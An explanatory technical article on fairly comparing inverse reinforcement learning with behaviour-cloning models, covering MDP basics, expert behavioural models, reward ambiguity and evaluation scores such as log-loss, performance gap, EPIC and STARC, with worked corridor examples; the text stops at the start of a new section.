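# How to compare inverse reinforcement learning with action-prediction models fairly

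## What do learning-from-demonstration models take in, and what do they give back?

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or apprenticeship learning, is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of a person, animal or other program that already has it, known as the expert. The recordings might show a driver on a motorway, a pilot flying a model helicopter, or an animal looking for food. One of the field's first successes was ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon driving project of 1988. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN's neural network, which had one hidden layer of five units and turned a 30-by-32 camera image into a steering command.

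Osa and colleagues divide the field into methods that replicate the expert's behaviour directly and methods that learn the objective behind it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes this as the difference between asking how an expert solves a task and asking why the expert acts that way. A method of the first kind, an action predictor, returns a rule that maps a situation to the expert's likely action. A method of the second kind, a reward learner, returns a function that scores situations, and someone still has to work out which actions lead to good scores. Reward learning is usually called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which goes from a reward to behaviour.

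*Learning from Demonstrations: Is It Worth Estimating a Reward Function?*, by Piot, Geist and Pietquin, compares the two families. The answer to the question in its title depends partly on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward used only for imitation may misrepresent the expert's motives without harm, as long as it helps the imitation. If the goal is to learn what the expert wants, a wrong reward is a failure even if the imitation looks good.

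### States, actions, rewards and time

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's world as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It also has a rule for where episodes start, a reward for every transition, and a discount factor, a horizon, or both. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

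Take a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The expert can step left or right. Cells 0 and 5 are exits, and an episode ends there. Stepping into cell 0 pays 1, stepping into cell 5 pays 2, and every other step pays nothing. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every cell. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

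G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An expert in cell 1 can leave on the left at once, for a return of 1. The right exit gives a reward of 2 on the fourth step, which is discounted by γ³. Its return is 1.46 if γ = 0.9 and 0.69 if γ = 0.7, so the best policy changes from going right to going left even though the rewards stay the same. A horizon, a fixed number of steps after which the episode ends, can have a similar effect. With a horizon of three steps, the expert can't reach the right exit from cell 1. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, require an MDP to have either γ below 1 or a finite horizon, since otherwise returns can grow without limit.

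By a common rule of thumb, a discount factor γ corresponds to looking about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ). So 0.9 means roughly 10 steps and 0.99 roughly 100. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used similar reasoning to choose 0.99 for a 128 by 128 grid, so that the expected horizon would be of the order of the grid's size. The rule is only a rough guide, because at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight. By Abbeel and Ng's truncation formula, an experimenter using that discount factor who wants an error below 0.01 (with rewards of at most 1) has to follow each episode for a little over 900 steps.

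The Q-value Q(s, a) of a policy is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q* is the Q-value of an optimal policy. An MDP solver is any procedure that computes an optimal policy for a given reward, either by planning with known transition probabilities or by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error in the environment or a simulator.

### Copying the action

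Behaviour cloning is the standard action predictor, and it is ordinary supervised learning. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe four steps: collect demonstrations, choose a model for the policy, choose a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, and minimise the loss. For discrete actions, a common loss is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability the model gives to the expert's action a in state s.

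That method needs only pairs of states and actions. It doesn't require a reward, a discount factor or transition probabilities, and the learner never has to interact with the environment. The states can be anything a classifier or regression model can take as input, including camera images.

Action-prediction models are weak in states where they have no data. Suppose the recordings in the corridor all start in cell 3 and show the expert walking right through cell 4 to the exit. A tabular learner, which learns the action for each state separately, learns nothing about cells 1 and 2. Abbeel and Ng used this kind of learner as a baseline. It repeats the expert's action wherever it has seen one and picks at random everywhere else. A neural network would extrapolate to cells 1 and 2, probably predicting "right", but whether that is correct depends on facts about the exits that the network never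 received. In longer tasks, errors tend to grow as the model acts, because small errors lead it into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. This problem is known as covariate shift.

### Looking for the reward

A reward learner starts from an MDP with the reward missing and looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy contains rules such as "turn right at this junction", which don't help at junctions the expert never passed. A reward learner could instead learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the recordings.

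The first algorithms came from Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised every reward under which a given policy is optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. In each state, the expert's action must lead to next states whose expected value is at least as high as the value any other action would lead to:

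Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

Here V(s′) is the expected return from state s′ onward under the expert's policy. The inequality includes the transition probabilities P explicitly, and V depends on γ. A method that checks this condition therefore needs both P and γ, whereas behaviour cloning needs neither.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, usually called feature matching, shows what the search looks like in practice. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w·φ(s); in driving, one feature might record whether the car has just hit another. The return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ, the policy's feature expectations, is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. The algorithm goes round a loop:

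1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its μ.
2. Find the weights w under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is smaller than a chosen ε.
4. Otherwise call an MDP solver to get the best policy for the reward w·φ, add that policy to the collection, and return to step 2.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the expert's. That mixture's return is also within ε of the expert's for every reward of the assumed form, including the true one. Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. With k features, the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), and each round calls the solver once. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the first factor of that bound by 100.

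Step 4 is planning, and most reward learners include it. Gammelli and colleagues summarise the whole family as alternating between updating the reward and updating the policy to do well under it. Even if a method finds its reward without planning, the user still has to plan afterwards to get actions.

Adversarial imitation falls between the two families. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), introduced in 2016, trains one network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and uses reinforcement learning to make the learner's behaviour harder to distinguish. The network serves as a reward during training, but the method returns a policy. Osa and colleagues classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning, while Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis group it with behaviour cloning under explicit imitation. A successor called AIRL is meant to return a usable reward as well.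 According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), it recovers the reward only under strong conditions, such as rewards that depend on the state alone and deterministic transitions.

### How the expert is supposed to act

A method that infers a reward from behaviour must assume how the two are related. Skalse and Abate call this assumption the behavioural model, and they consider three such models standard.

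In the simplest model of the expert, the expert is optimal and takes an action only if it has the highest Q*(s, a) in that state. A single mistake in the recordings contradicts this model, unless the reward makes that mistake optimal too.

The Boltzmann-rational expert prefers better actions but sometimes takes worse ones:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b)), summing over all actions b

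The number β sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. In cell 4 of the corridor, with γ = 0.9, stepping right is worth 2, and stepping left is worth 1.62 because the expert can turn round and still leave on the right. The expert steps right 59% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% of the time with β = 10.

The third model, maximum causal entropy, gives the expert a second goal. Besides reward, the expert collects a bonus for acting unpredictably, and maximises the expected value of

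Σ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(· | sₜ))]

where H is the entropy of the action probabilities (zero for a certain choice, log 2 for a fair coin) and α is the size of the bonus. The resulting policy is again a softmax, but over a "soft" Q-value that counts future bonuses:

π(a | s) = exp(Qₛ(s, a)/α) / Σ exp(Qₛ(s, b)/α)

Qₛ(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γα log Σ exp(Qₛ(s′, b)/α)]

The last two formulas can give very different policies, even though they look similar. With α = 1 in the corridor, the maximum-causal-entropy expert in cell 4 takes the exit only about 7% of the time, against 59% for the Boltzmann expert with β = 1. Leaving ends the entropy bonuses, and a walker who tossed a fair coin forever would collect log 2/(1−0.9), or about 6.9, which is much more than the exit's 2. With α = 0.1 the bonus shrinks and the expert leaves about 98% of the time. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement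 Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, maximum-causal-entropy policies may take suboptimal actions with high probability. A Boltzmann expert, by contrast, always gives the best action the highest probability.

Both softmax models assign nonzero probability to any set of demonstrations, even one full of mistakes, which is a practical advantage when the demonstrations are recordings of people. Gleave and Toyer make this point for the causal-entropy version.

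### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the expert is optimal, the recordings are unlimited and the transition probabilities are known exactly. The reward is still not determined.

The simplest alternative is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is consistent with any expert. In feature matching it corresponds to w = 0, which, as Gammelli and colleagues observe, satisfies the requirement that the expert do at least as well as every other policy. The Boltzmann model can usually rule out a zero reward, because under that reward it predicts a uniformly random choice in every state, and most recordings don't fit that prediction.

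Rescaling the reward also creates ambiguity. If the exits give rewards of 10 and 20 instead of 1 and 2, the best policy stays the same. For a Boltzmann expert, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so behaviour alone cannot show whether the expert has strong preferences or chooses with little randomness. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that an optimal policy also stays optimal if every reward increases by a constant. That holds when episodes never end. In the corridor, where an episode ends at an exit, a bonus of 1 per step would make the expert stay inside, because staying forever would be worth 10 and leaving from cell 4 only 3.

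Potential shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Consider two states, A and B, in which the expert can stay or move to the other, with γ = 0.9. The original reward is 1 for staying in B and 0 for anything else. Let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Transition | R | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
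| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Going from A to B and staying there returns 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 under R. Under R′ it also returns 9, all of it from the first step. Staying in A returns 0 under both. From B, staying put returns 10 under R and 0 under R′, while moving to A and remaining there returns 0 under R and −10 under R′. Every policy keeps its return when it starts in A and loses exactly 10 when it starts in B, so the ranking of policies from each state stays the same. This works for any Φ, because the added terms cancel along an episode and leave only −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state. The action probabilities in the softmax models don't change either, because the values of all actions in a state fall by the same amount. Yet the two rewards describe very different motives. Under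 R the expert enjoys being in B, whereas under R′ the expert enjoys arriving there, gets nothing from staying, and dreads leaving.

Rescaling and shaping are harmless to someone who only wants good behaviour in the same environment. Gleave and Toyer warn of another kind of ambiguity that does change the best policy, though perhaps only in states the recordings never reach. For example, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 2 at the right exit, the corridor recordings that start in cell 3 fit a left-exit reward of either 1 or 2, since the right exit is closer to cell 3. But from cell 1, a solver walks right if the left-exit reward is 1 and leaves by the left exit if it is 2. The reward learner therefore produces an action in cell 1, where the behaviour cloner has no data, but the demonstrations don't determine which action.

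Every reward learner therefore needs a way to break ties. Ng and Russell chose the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from other policies, which turns the search into a linear program. Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the highest-entropy distribution over trajectories that matches the expert's feature totals. In a deterministic environment, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. When transitions are random, the causal version is the right one. Gleave and Toyer describe its training loop, which repeatedly solves for the soft-optimal policy under the current weights, then moves the weights a little towards the features the expert collects more of than that policy does. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that relative entropy IRL instead measures entropy relative to a baseline policy.

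Some newer methods build on supervised learning. Klein, Geist and colleagues introduced SCIRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. It gets its reward from a classifier and so avoids repeated calls to a solver. Policy-to-reward methods first clone the expert, then convert the cloned policy into a reward by regression. Many rewards fit, so the user has to fix something in advance to pick one, such as the reward of a "do nothing" action.

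These methods differ in their learning rules, inputs and assumptions. If a feature matcher given an exact transition model and the expert's true discount factor scores higher than a behaviour cloner given only the same recordings, it is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the learning rule or the extra information made the difference. Similarly, simulating the expert with one of the three behavioural models favours whichever method assumes that model. In the table, "to act" marks methods that can learn a reward without a solver but need one to produce behaviour from it.

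| Method | Output | MDP solver? | Needs γ? | State spaces | Assumed expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Policy | No | No | Any that a classifier or regression accepts | Acts on the current state; no assumption about goals |
| Linear-programming IRL | Reward | To act; also during learning if only trajectories are available | Yes | Finite; infinite with linear approximation | Optimal |
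| Feature matching, as in Abbeel and Ng | Mixture of policies, with reward weights | Yes, in every round | Yes | Finite in the theory | Tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features; need not succeed |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Reward and policy | Yes, inside the training loop | Yes, unless the horizon is finite | Finite in the basic form; continuous in later versions | Softmax, with an entropy bonus |
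| SCIRL | Reward | To act | Yes | Finite; extends to compact spaces | Deterministic |
| Relative entropy IRL | Reward | To act; learning uses trajectories from a baseline policy | Only if it discounts the features | Finite or continuous | Favours high-reward trajectories, relative to the baseline |
| Adversarial imitation | Policy; AIRL also returns a reward | Yes, reinforcement learning in the environment | Usually, for the reinforcement learning | Finite or continuous | Softmax, with an entropy bonus |
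| Policy-to-reward methods | Policy, then reward | To act on the reward; the cloned policy acts without one | Yes, for the reward | Finite or continuous | Softmax, with every action possible |

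## How can a learned reward and a learned action rule be scored on one scale?

Behaviour cloning returns a policy and inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward, and no formula compares the two directly. The usual solution is to run an MDP solver on the learned reward, then score the resulting policy alongside the cloned one. Action match, log-loss, the performance gap, feature-expectation error and trajectory distances all work this way. A distance between rewards instead requires a reward from both models.

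These scores can disagree badly, so it helps to have an example where each is easy to calculate. Suppose a corridor has ten sections. Each section ends in a left door and a right door, which both lead to the next section, and a trapdoor, which ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the far end, and there is no discounting. The expert always takes the left door. Model A takes the left door with probability 0.95 and the trapdoor with probability 0.05. Model B takes the left or right door with equal probability. Model A reaches the end in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of episodes, while Model B always reaches it.

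### Scores on recorded actions

Action match is the share of test states in which the model picks the expert's action:

action match = (1/N) Σ 1[π̂(sᵢ) = aᵢ]

The sum runs over N recorded state-action pairs that the model did not train on, π̂ is the model's policy, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two actions agree and 0 otherwise. Arora and Doshi call this measure "learned behaviour accuracy". It needs no true reward, simulator or action probabilities, which probably explains its popularity. In the corridor, model A scores 95% and model B 50%, although only B always reaches the end.

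The score is misleading here because it counts a fall through the trapdoor and a harmless choice of door as the same mistake. Arora and Doshi note more generally that a difference in a single state can decide whether the task succeeds, yet barely change a measure of how close two policies are. The score also covers only states that the expert visited, so it doesn't measure what the model does after its first mistake.

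When episodes are short, a high action match limits how much return the learner can lose. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives the standard bound for a deterministic expert. If an episode has H steps and a total reward between 0 and R, the learner's expected return falls short of the expert's by at most about R·H times the error rate. For model A the bound is 1 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the true shortfall is 0.40. For model B the bound is 5, which is too loose to be useful because the true shortfall is 0. The bound can't be improved in general, because some three-state MDPs reach it. So a low action match doesn't show that a model is bad, and a high one is reassuring only if the error rate is small compared with 1/H.

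A tester also has to decide how to choose an action from a model's probabilities. If the tester takes the most probable action, model A matches the expert 100% of the time, but that policy differs from the one described above and never falls through a trapdoor. The test should use the same rule the model uses when it acts. If the expert acts at random, even a perfect model will fail to predict some of its actions.

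Log-loss uses the probabilities themselves:

log-loss = −(1/N) Σ log π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Model A's log-loss is −log 0.95, or 0.051 per step, and model B's is log 2, or 0.693. The ranking is the same as for action match, and wrong for the same reason. Log-loss does separate a model that gives the expert's action 51% from one that gives it 99%, which action match can't do when the tester takes the most probable action. (With continuous actions, densities replace the probabilities, and the loss can be negative.)

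An action predictor trained with log-loss outputs action probabilities directly, but a reward learner needs a behavioural model to turn its reward into probabilities, so its score depends on that model as well as on the reward. Suppose the recorded expert always steps right in cell 4 of the six-cell corridor from the previous section. Under the Boltzmann model, the correct reward gets a log-loss of 0.52 there if β = 1 and 0.02 if β = 10, although β isn't part of the reward. If a reward learner instead passes its reward to an ordinary solver that returns one best action per state, every other action gets probability zero, and a single mismatch with the expert makes the log-loss infinite.

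A training loss is not always a log-loss, even if the software labels both "validation loss". In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) examined four action-prediction networks that controlled a cheap robot arm to put a ball in a basket. One was trained to minimize the error in its actions. The other three were trained to repair deliberately corrupted demonstrations, so their losses aren't on the same scale as the first network's. For two of these three, the loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to five-fold during training, while the error in their actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%.

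Cowling therefore measured the average error of the networks' actions, which is roughly the continuous counterpart of action match, and compared these errors with the results of 930 runs on the arm from an earlier study. With 200 training demonstrations, networks with lower held-out error tended to succeed less often (the rank correlation between error and success was +0.90). The network with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure, because the human demonstrator always moved.

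Part of that reversal comes from the scoring, since the networks predicted different numbers of steps ahead and errors grow with distance into the future. But two of the networks both predicted 50 steps, and their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while their success rates were 38% and 73%. Among the attempts in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%, so here the action error was a decent guide for those attempts. This is one task on one arm, but the mechanism looks general, because a test set of expert states can't expose a failure that happens in states the expert never stays in.

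### Scores that need the model to act

The performance gap measures results:

performance gap = J(π_E) − J(π̂)

J is the expected return under the true reward, π_E is the expert's policy and π̂ is the model's. The gap is 0.40 for model A and 0 for model B, which ranks B first. The gap can be negative because a learner may do better than an imperfect expert.

Computing this score requires the true reward, which is usually available only when the experimenter built the task. It also requires a simulator or a transition model to run the policy in. Both kinds of model can be scored this way, but a solver must first turn the learned reward into a policy.

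Arora and Doshi recommend a related measure called inverse learning error, ‖V^{π_E} − V^{π̂}‖, which compares the values of the two policies in every state, again under the true reward. The performance gap averages only over starting states, so it can miss losses from other states. In the six-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, a reward learner that wrongly values the left exit at 2 instead of 1 still walks right from cell 3. If all episodes start there, its performance gap is zero. From cells 1 and 2, it would leave by the left exit and lose 0.46 and 0.72 respectively. Inverse learning error includes those losses. It is zero whenever both policies are optimal, even if they choose different actions.

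A good return doesn't show that a learned reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward learner that infers the order A, C, B. As long as A is reachable, the learner's policy goes to A and looks perfect. If A becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least favourite. The opposite error also occurs, when reinforcement learning fails to optimise a correct reward and the poor return is blamed on the reward learner.

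The choice of policy matters too, because it can make the same training run look like a success or a failure. Gleave and colleagues tested the adversarial method AIRL, which trains a policy and a reward together, on a task where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. A policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.19. AIRL's own policies did about as well, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05 for two versions of the method. When the experimenters discarded those policies and trained new ones on AIRL's final rewards, the returns fell to −27.3 and −30.7. On this task, AIRL therefore imitated well but learned poor rewards.

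Feature-expectation error avoids the need for a true reward. The tester chooses features φ, such as speed or distance to other cars, and averages their discounted totals over N episodes:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)

error = ‖μ̂_E − μ̂_π̂‖

The outer sum runs over episodes and the inner sum over time steps. As in feature matching, this error is an upper bound on the performance gap, apart from sampling noise, for every reward that is a weighted sum of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that a model can therefore do well on such rewards without reproducing all of the expert's behaviour.

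The score needs a discount factor or a finite horizon, and some way to run the model. It also depends heavily on the chosen features. If the only feature in the ten-section corridor is "reached the end", the error is 0.40 for model A and 0 for model B. If the only feature is "went through a left door", the expert collects 10 per episode, model A averages 7.6 and model B collects 5, so model A has the smaller error. Testing with the same features that a feature-matching method trained on gives that method an advantage, because its training minimises this error.

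### Comparing whole trajectories

A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode. A policy and an environment together give every possible trajectory a probability, which we can write P_E for the expert and P_π̂ for the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use two standard measures of how far apart these distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the squared Hellinger distance:

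KL = Σ P_E(τ) log [P_E(τ) / P_π̂(τ)]

H² = Σ (√P_E(τ) − √P_π̂(τ))²

The sums run over all trajectories τ. KL ranges from 0 to infinity and H² from 0 to 2, and H² never exceeds KL.

It might seem that a tester would need the transition probabilities for this, but they cancel. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities and its action probabilities, and the expert and the model face the same transitions. What remains of KL is

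KL = expected total of [log π_E(aₜ | sₜ) − log π̂(aₜ | sₜ)] along the expert's trajectories

Trajectory KL is the model's total log-loss minus the log-loss that the expert's own policy would get. The expert's log-loss is the same for every model, so trajectory KL ranks models in the same order as log-loss, provided the test data contain enough episodes and each episode is complete. It has the same weakness as log-loss in the corridor. Its appeal is theoretical, because maximum-likelihood cloning and entropy-regularised IRL both minimise it.

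Squared Hellinger distance (H²) penalizes rare, severe errors in a model's probabilities less than KL divergence does. Suppose a deterministic model agrees with a deterministic expert throughout 99% of episodes and takes one different action in the remaining 1%. Its KL divergence is infinite, whereas its H² is 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02. H² is therefore the better choice for reward learners whose solver returns a single action per state.

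Foster and colleagues also show that, for a deterministic expert, the performance gap is at most 4R·H², whatever the episode length. If a finite set of candidate policies contains the expert's, cloning with log-loss on n demonstrations gives, with high probability, an H² of order 1/n, and the episode length affects that rate only through the number of candidates. The ordinary guarantee for the per-step error is also of order 1/n, but the older bound, which has a factor of R·H, multiplies that error by the episode length H. The proof applies to any learner whose H² is known to be small, including a policy derived from a learned reward. If the expert is stochastic, the guarantee weakens, and the gap may shrink only with the square root of H².

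For both models in the corridor, the scores come out as follows.

| Score | Needed besides test demonstrations | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action match | Nothing | 95% | 50% | A |
| Log-loss per step | Model's action probabilities | 0.051 | 0.693 | A |
| Trajectory KL | Action probabilities of model and expert | 0.51 | 6.93 | A |
| Squared Hellinger | Action probabilities of model and expert | 0.45 | 1.94 | A |
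| Feature error, "left door" | Features and a simulator | 2.4 | 5 | A |
| Feature error, "reached the end" | Features and a simulator | 0.40 | 0 | B |
| Performance gap | True reward and a simulator | 0.40 | 0 | B |

These numbers are all correct. Model A behaves more like the expert, and model B gets better results. A small trajectory distance guarantees a small performance gap, but a large distance doesn't guarantee a large gap, because the model may differ from the expert in ways that the reward ignores.

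### Distances between rewards

An experimenter who knows the true reward can compare the learned reward with it directly, without comparing policies, but the Euclidean distance between them (the square root of the summed squared differences) is close to meaningless. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain why in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by a large constant can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are almost the same point, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

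The two-state example from the previous section shows how poorly Euclidean distance can compare rewards. The reward R and its shaped version R′ rank policies identically, but the distance between them is 13.5. The distance from R to −R, which rewards the opposite behavior, is only 2.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed to repair this. The calculation has three steps:

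1. Canonicalise: replace each reward by a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it only in harmless ways.
2. Normalise: divide the result by its length, so that scale no longer matters (a reward that has become zero everywhere stays as it is).
3. Compare: measure an ordinary distance between the two results.

The harmless changes in step 1 are potential shaping and a second one called S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to one of two next states with equal chance. Paying 1 in either case is then equivalent to paying 2 in one and 0 in the other, since the expected reward for the action is the same. One formula that removes both changes is

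c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

Here S′ is the random next state, and V is the value function, under R, of any fixed policy the tester likes.

In the two-state example, let the fixed policy be "always stay", with γ = 0.9. Under R, state A has value 0 and state B has value 10. The formula turns R into 0 for staying in A, 0.9 × 10 = 9 for moving to B, 1 − 10 + 9 = 0 for staying in B, and −10 for moving to A, which is R′. Under R′, both states have value 0, so the formula leaves R′ unchanged and gives the same result for both rewards. The table adds three more rewards and uses half the Euclidean distance in step 3 so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

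| Reward | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to A | Euclidean distance from R | STARC distance from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R′, the shaped version | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 | 13.5 | 0 |
| Ten times R | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 for each arrival in B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| −R | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The arrival reward would make an agent shuttle between the states to collect it repeatedly. This reward is the closest of the four to R by Euclidean distance. A different fixed policy in step 1 would change the 0.41 but not the zeros.

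A STARC distance of zero means that the two rewards put all policies in the same order, from best to worst, in the given environment and with the given discount factor. A small distance comes with a guarantee too. Suppose policy π₂ does at least as well as π₁ under the learned reward. Then switching from π₁ to π₂ can lose, under the true reward, at most

U · (max J − min J) · d

Here d is the distance, max J − min J is the range of returns that the true reward allows, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the rewards. A matching lower bound also holds, so a large distance means that some such switch would lose a lot of true return. The best policy may still be the same, though. Skalse and Abate note that two rewards can share all their optimal policies and still rank the other policies differently, so a learned reward may have a positive STARC distance and a performance gap of zero.

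An older and widely used distance is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which Gleave and colleagues introduced. It also removes shaping and then compares, but with a different formula:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The states S and S′ and the action A are drawn independently from distributions that the tester chooses, and ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions. EPIC doesn't use transition probabilities, so in the two-state example it would use a reward for "stay in A, end up in B", which never happens. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that this can be a problem in practice, because EPIC can query a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate.

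Skalse and colleagues raise further objections to EPIC. Its bound on the possible loss scales with the size of the reward's entries, which can be enormous even when the range of achievable returns is tiny. A policy can therefore lose almost everything there was to gain despite a small EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues also prove that some pairs of rewards order policies identically in every environment but have a positive EPIC distance. In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. For such reasons, Skalse and Abate (2024) chose STARC over EPIC to measure errors in inferred rewards in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*.

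EPIC is designed not to depend on the environment's dynamics, however, and sometimes that is what the tester wants. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move works as intended, both lead to the same best path. If the agent sometimes slips, one of them makes a detour worthwhile. Their EPIC distance is 0.27 in either case, so the tester can detect the difference without testing in the slippery environment. *STARC* recommends instead using the transition probabilities of the environment where the reward will be used, which works if the tester knows that environment. When the reward has to work under unknown dynamics, EPIC may still be a reasonable choice, although its guarantees are weaker.

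Both distances are harder to compute in large environments. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC becomes unreliable when most transitions are missing from the sample. STARC, in the version above, needs value functions, which are harder to estimate. Nyanhongo and colleagues propose their own distance for sparse samples. Sampling noise affects STARC as well. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9, on a scale up to 2, between a reward and its own shaped version, when the true distance is 0. Their estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order, so such estimates seem safer for ranking rewards than as absolute numbers.

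The sample also has to include the places where the rewards differ. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that equals the true one except near a false goal, where it is higher. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, who never goes near the false goal, and 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on AIRL's rewards.

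A behaviour cloner has no reward, so it can't be scored by reward distance. You can convert a cloned policy into a reward, for instance by treating the logarithm of each action probability as the reward for that action. But the score then depends on both the cloner and the conversion, so a bad score doesn't show which of them failed.

### Which score suits which purpose

When the goal is to predict what the expert will do next, log-loss on held-out episodes is the natural score, reported with action match because that is easier to interpret. Model A's first place is justified for this purpose. Both kinds of model can be compared on these scores if researchers specify the reward learner's behavioural model, including β, and fix it before seeing the test data.

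If the aim of imitation is to do the task as well as the expert, the right measure is the performance gap, or the success rate where no numerical reward exists. Model B wins in this case. Feature-expectation error is a reasonable substitute when the tester knows which features the reward depends on but not their weights. If the aim is to act the way the expert does, as with a simulated pedestrian or a model of an animal, the choice of door matters even though it earns no reward, and a trajectory distance measures that.

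Testing whether a model has learned what the expert wants requires a distance between rewards, preferably STARC, calculated with the dynamics and discount factor of the environment where the reward will be used. The example of the user with the order A, B, C shows that neither a high action match nor a small performance gap can replace this distance. When no true reward is available, the nearest practical check is to train a fresh policy on the learned reward in a changed environment and see whether it still behaves sensibly.

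## Can a reward be turned into action predictions, and action predictions into a reward?

Both conversions are possible. Solving the MDP for a given reward produces a policy. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, taking the logarithm of each probability produces a reward, but that reward can fail as soon as the environment changes.

An expert stands in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a café, where the expert can eat or leave. The right door leads to an empty room, where the expert can sit or leave. The episode ends after this second action, and there is no discounting. Eating has a reward of log 7, or about 1.95, and every other action has a reward of zero. The expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with an entropy bonus of α = 1.

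### From a reward to a policy

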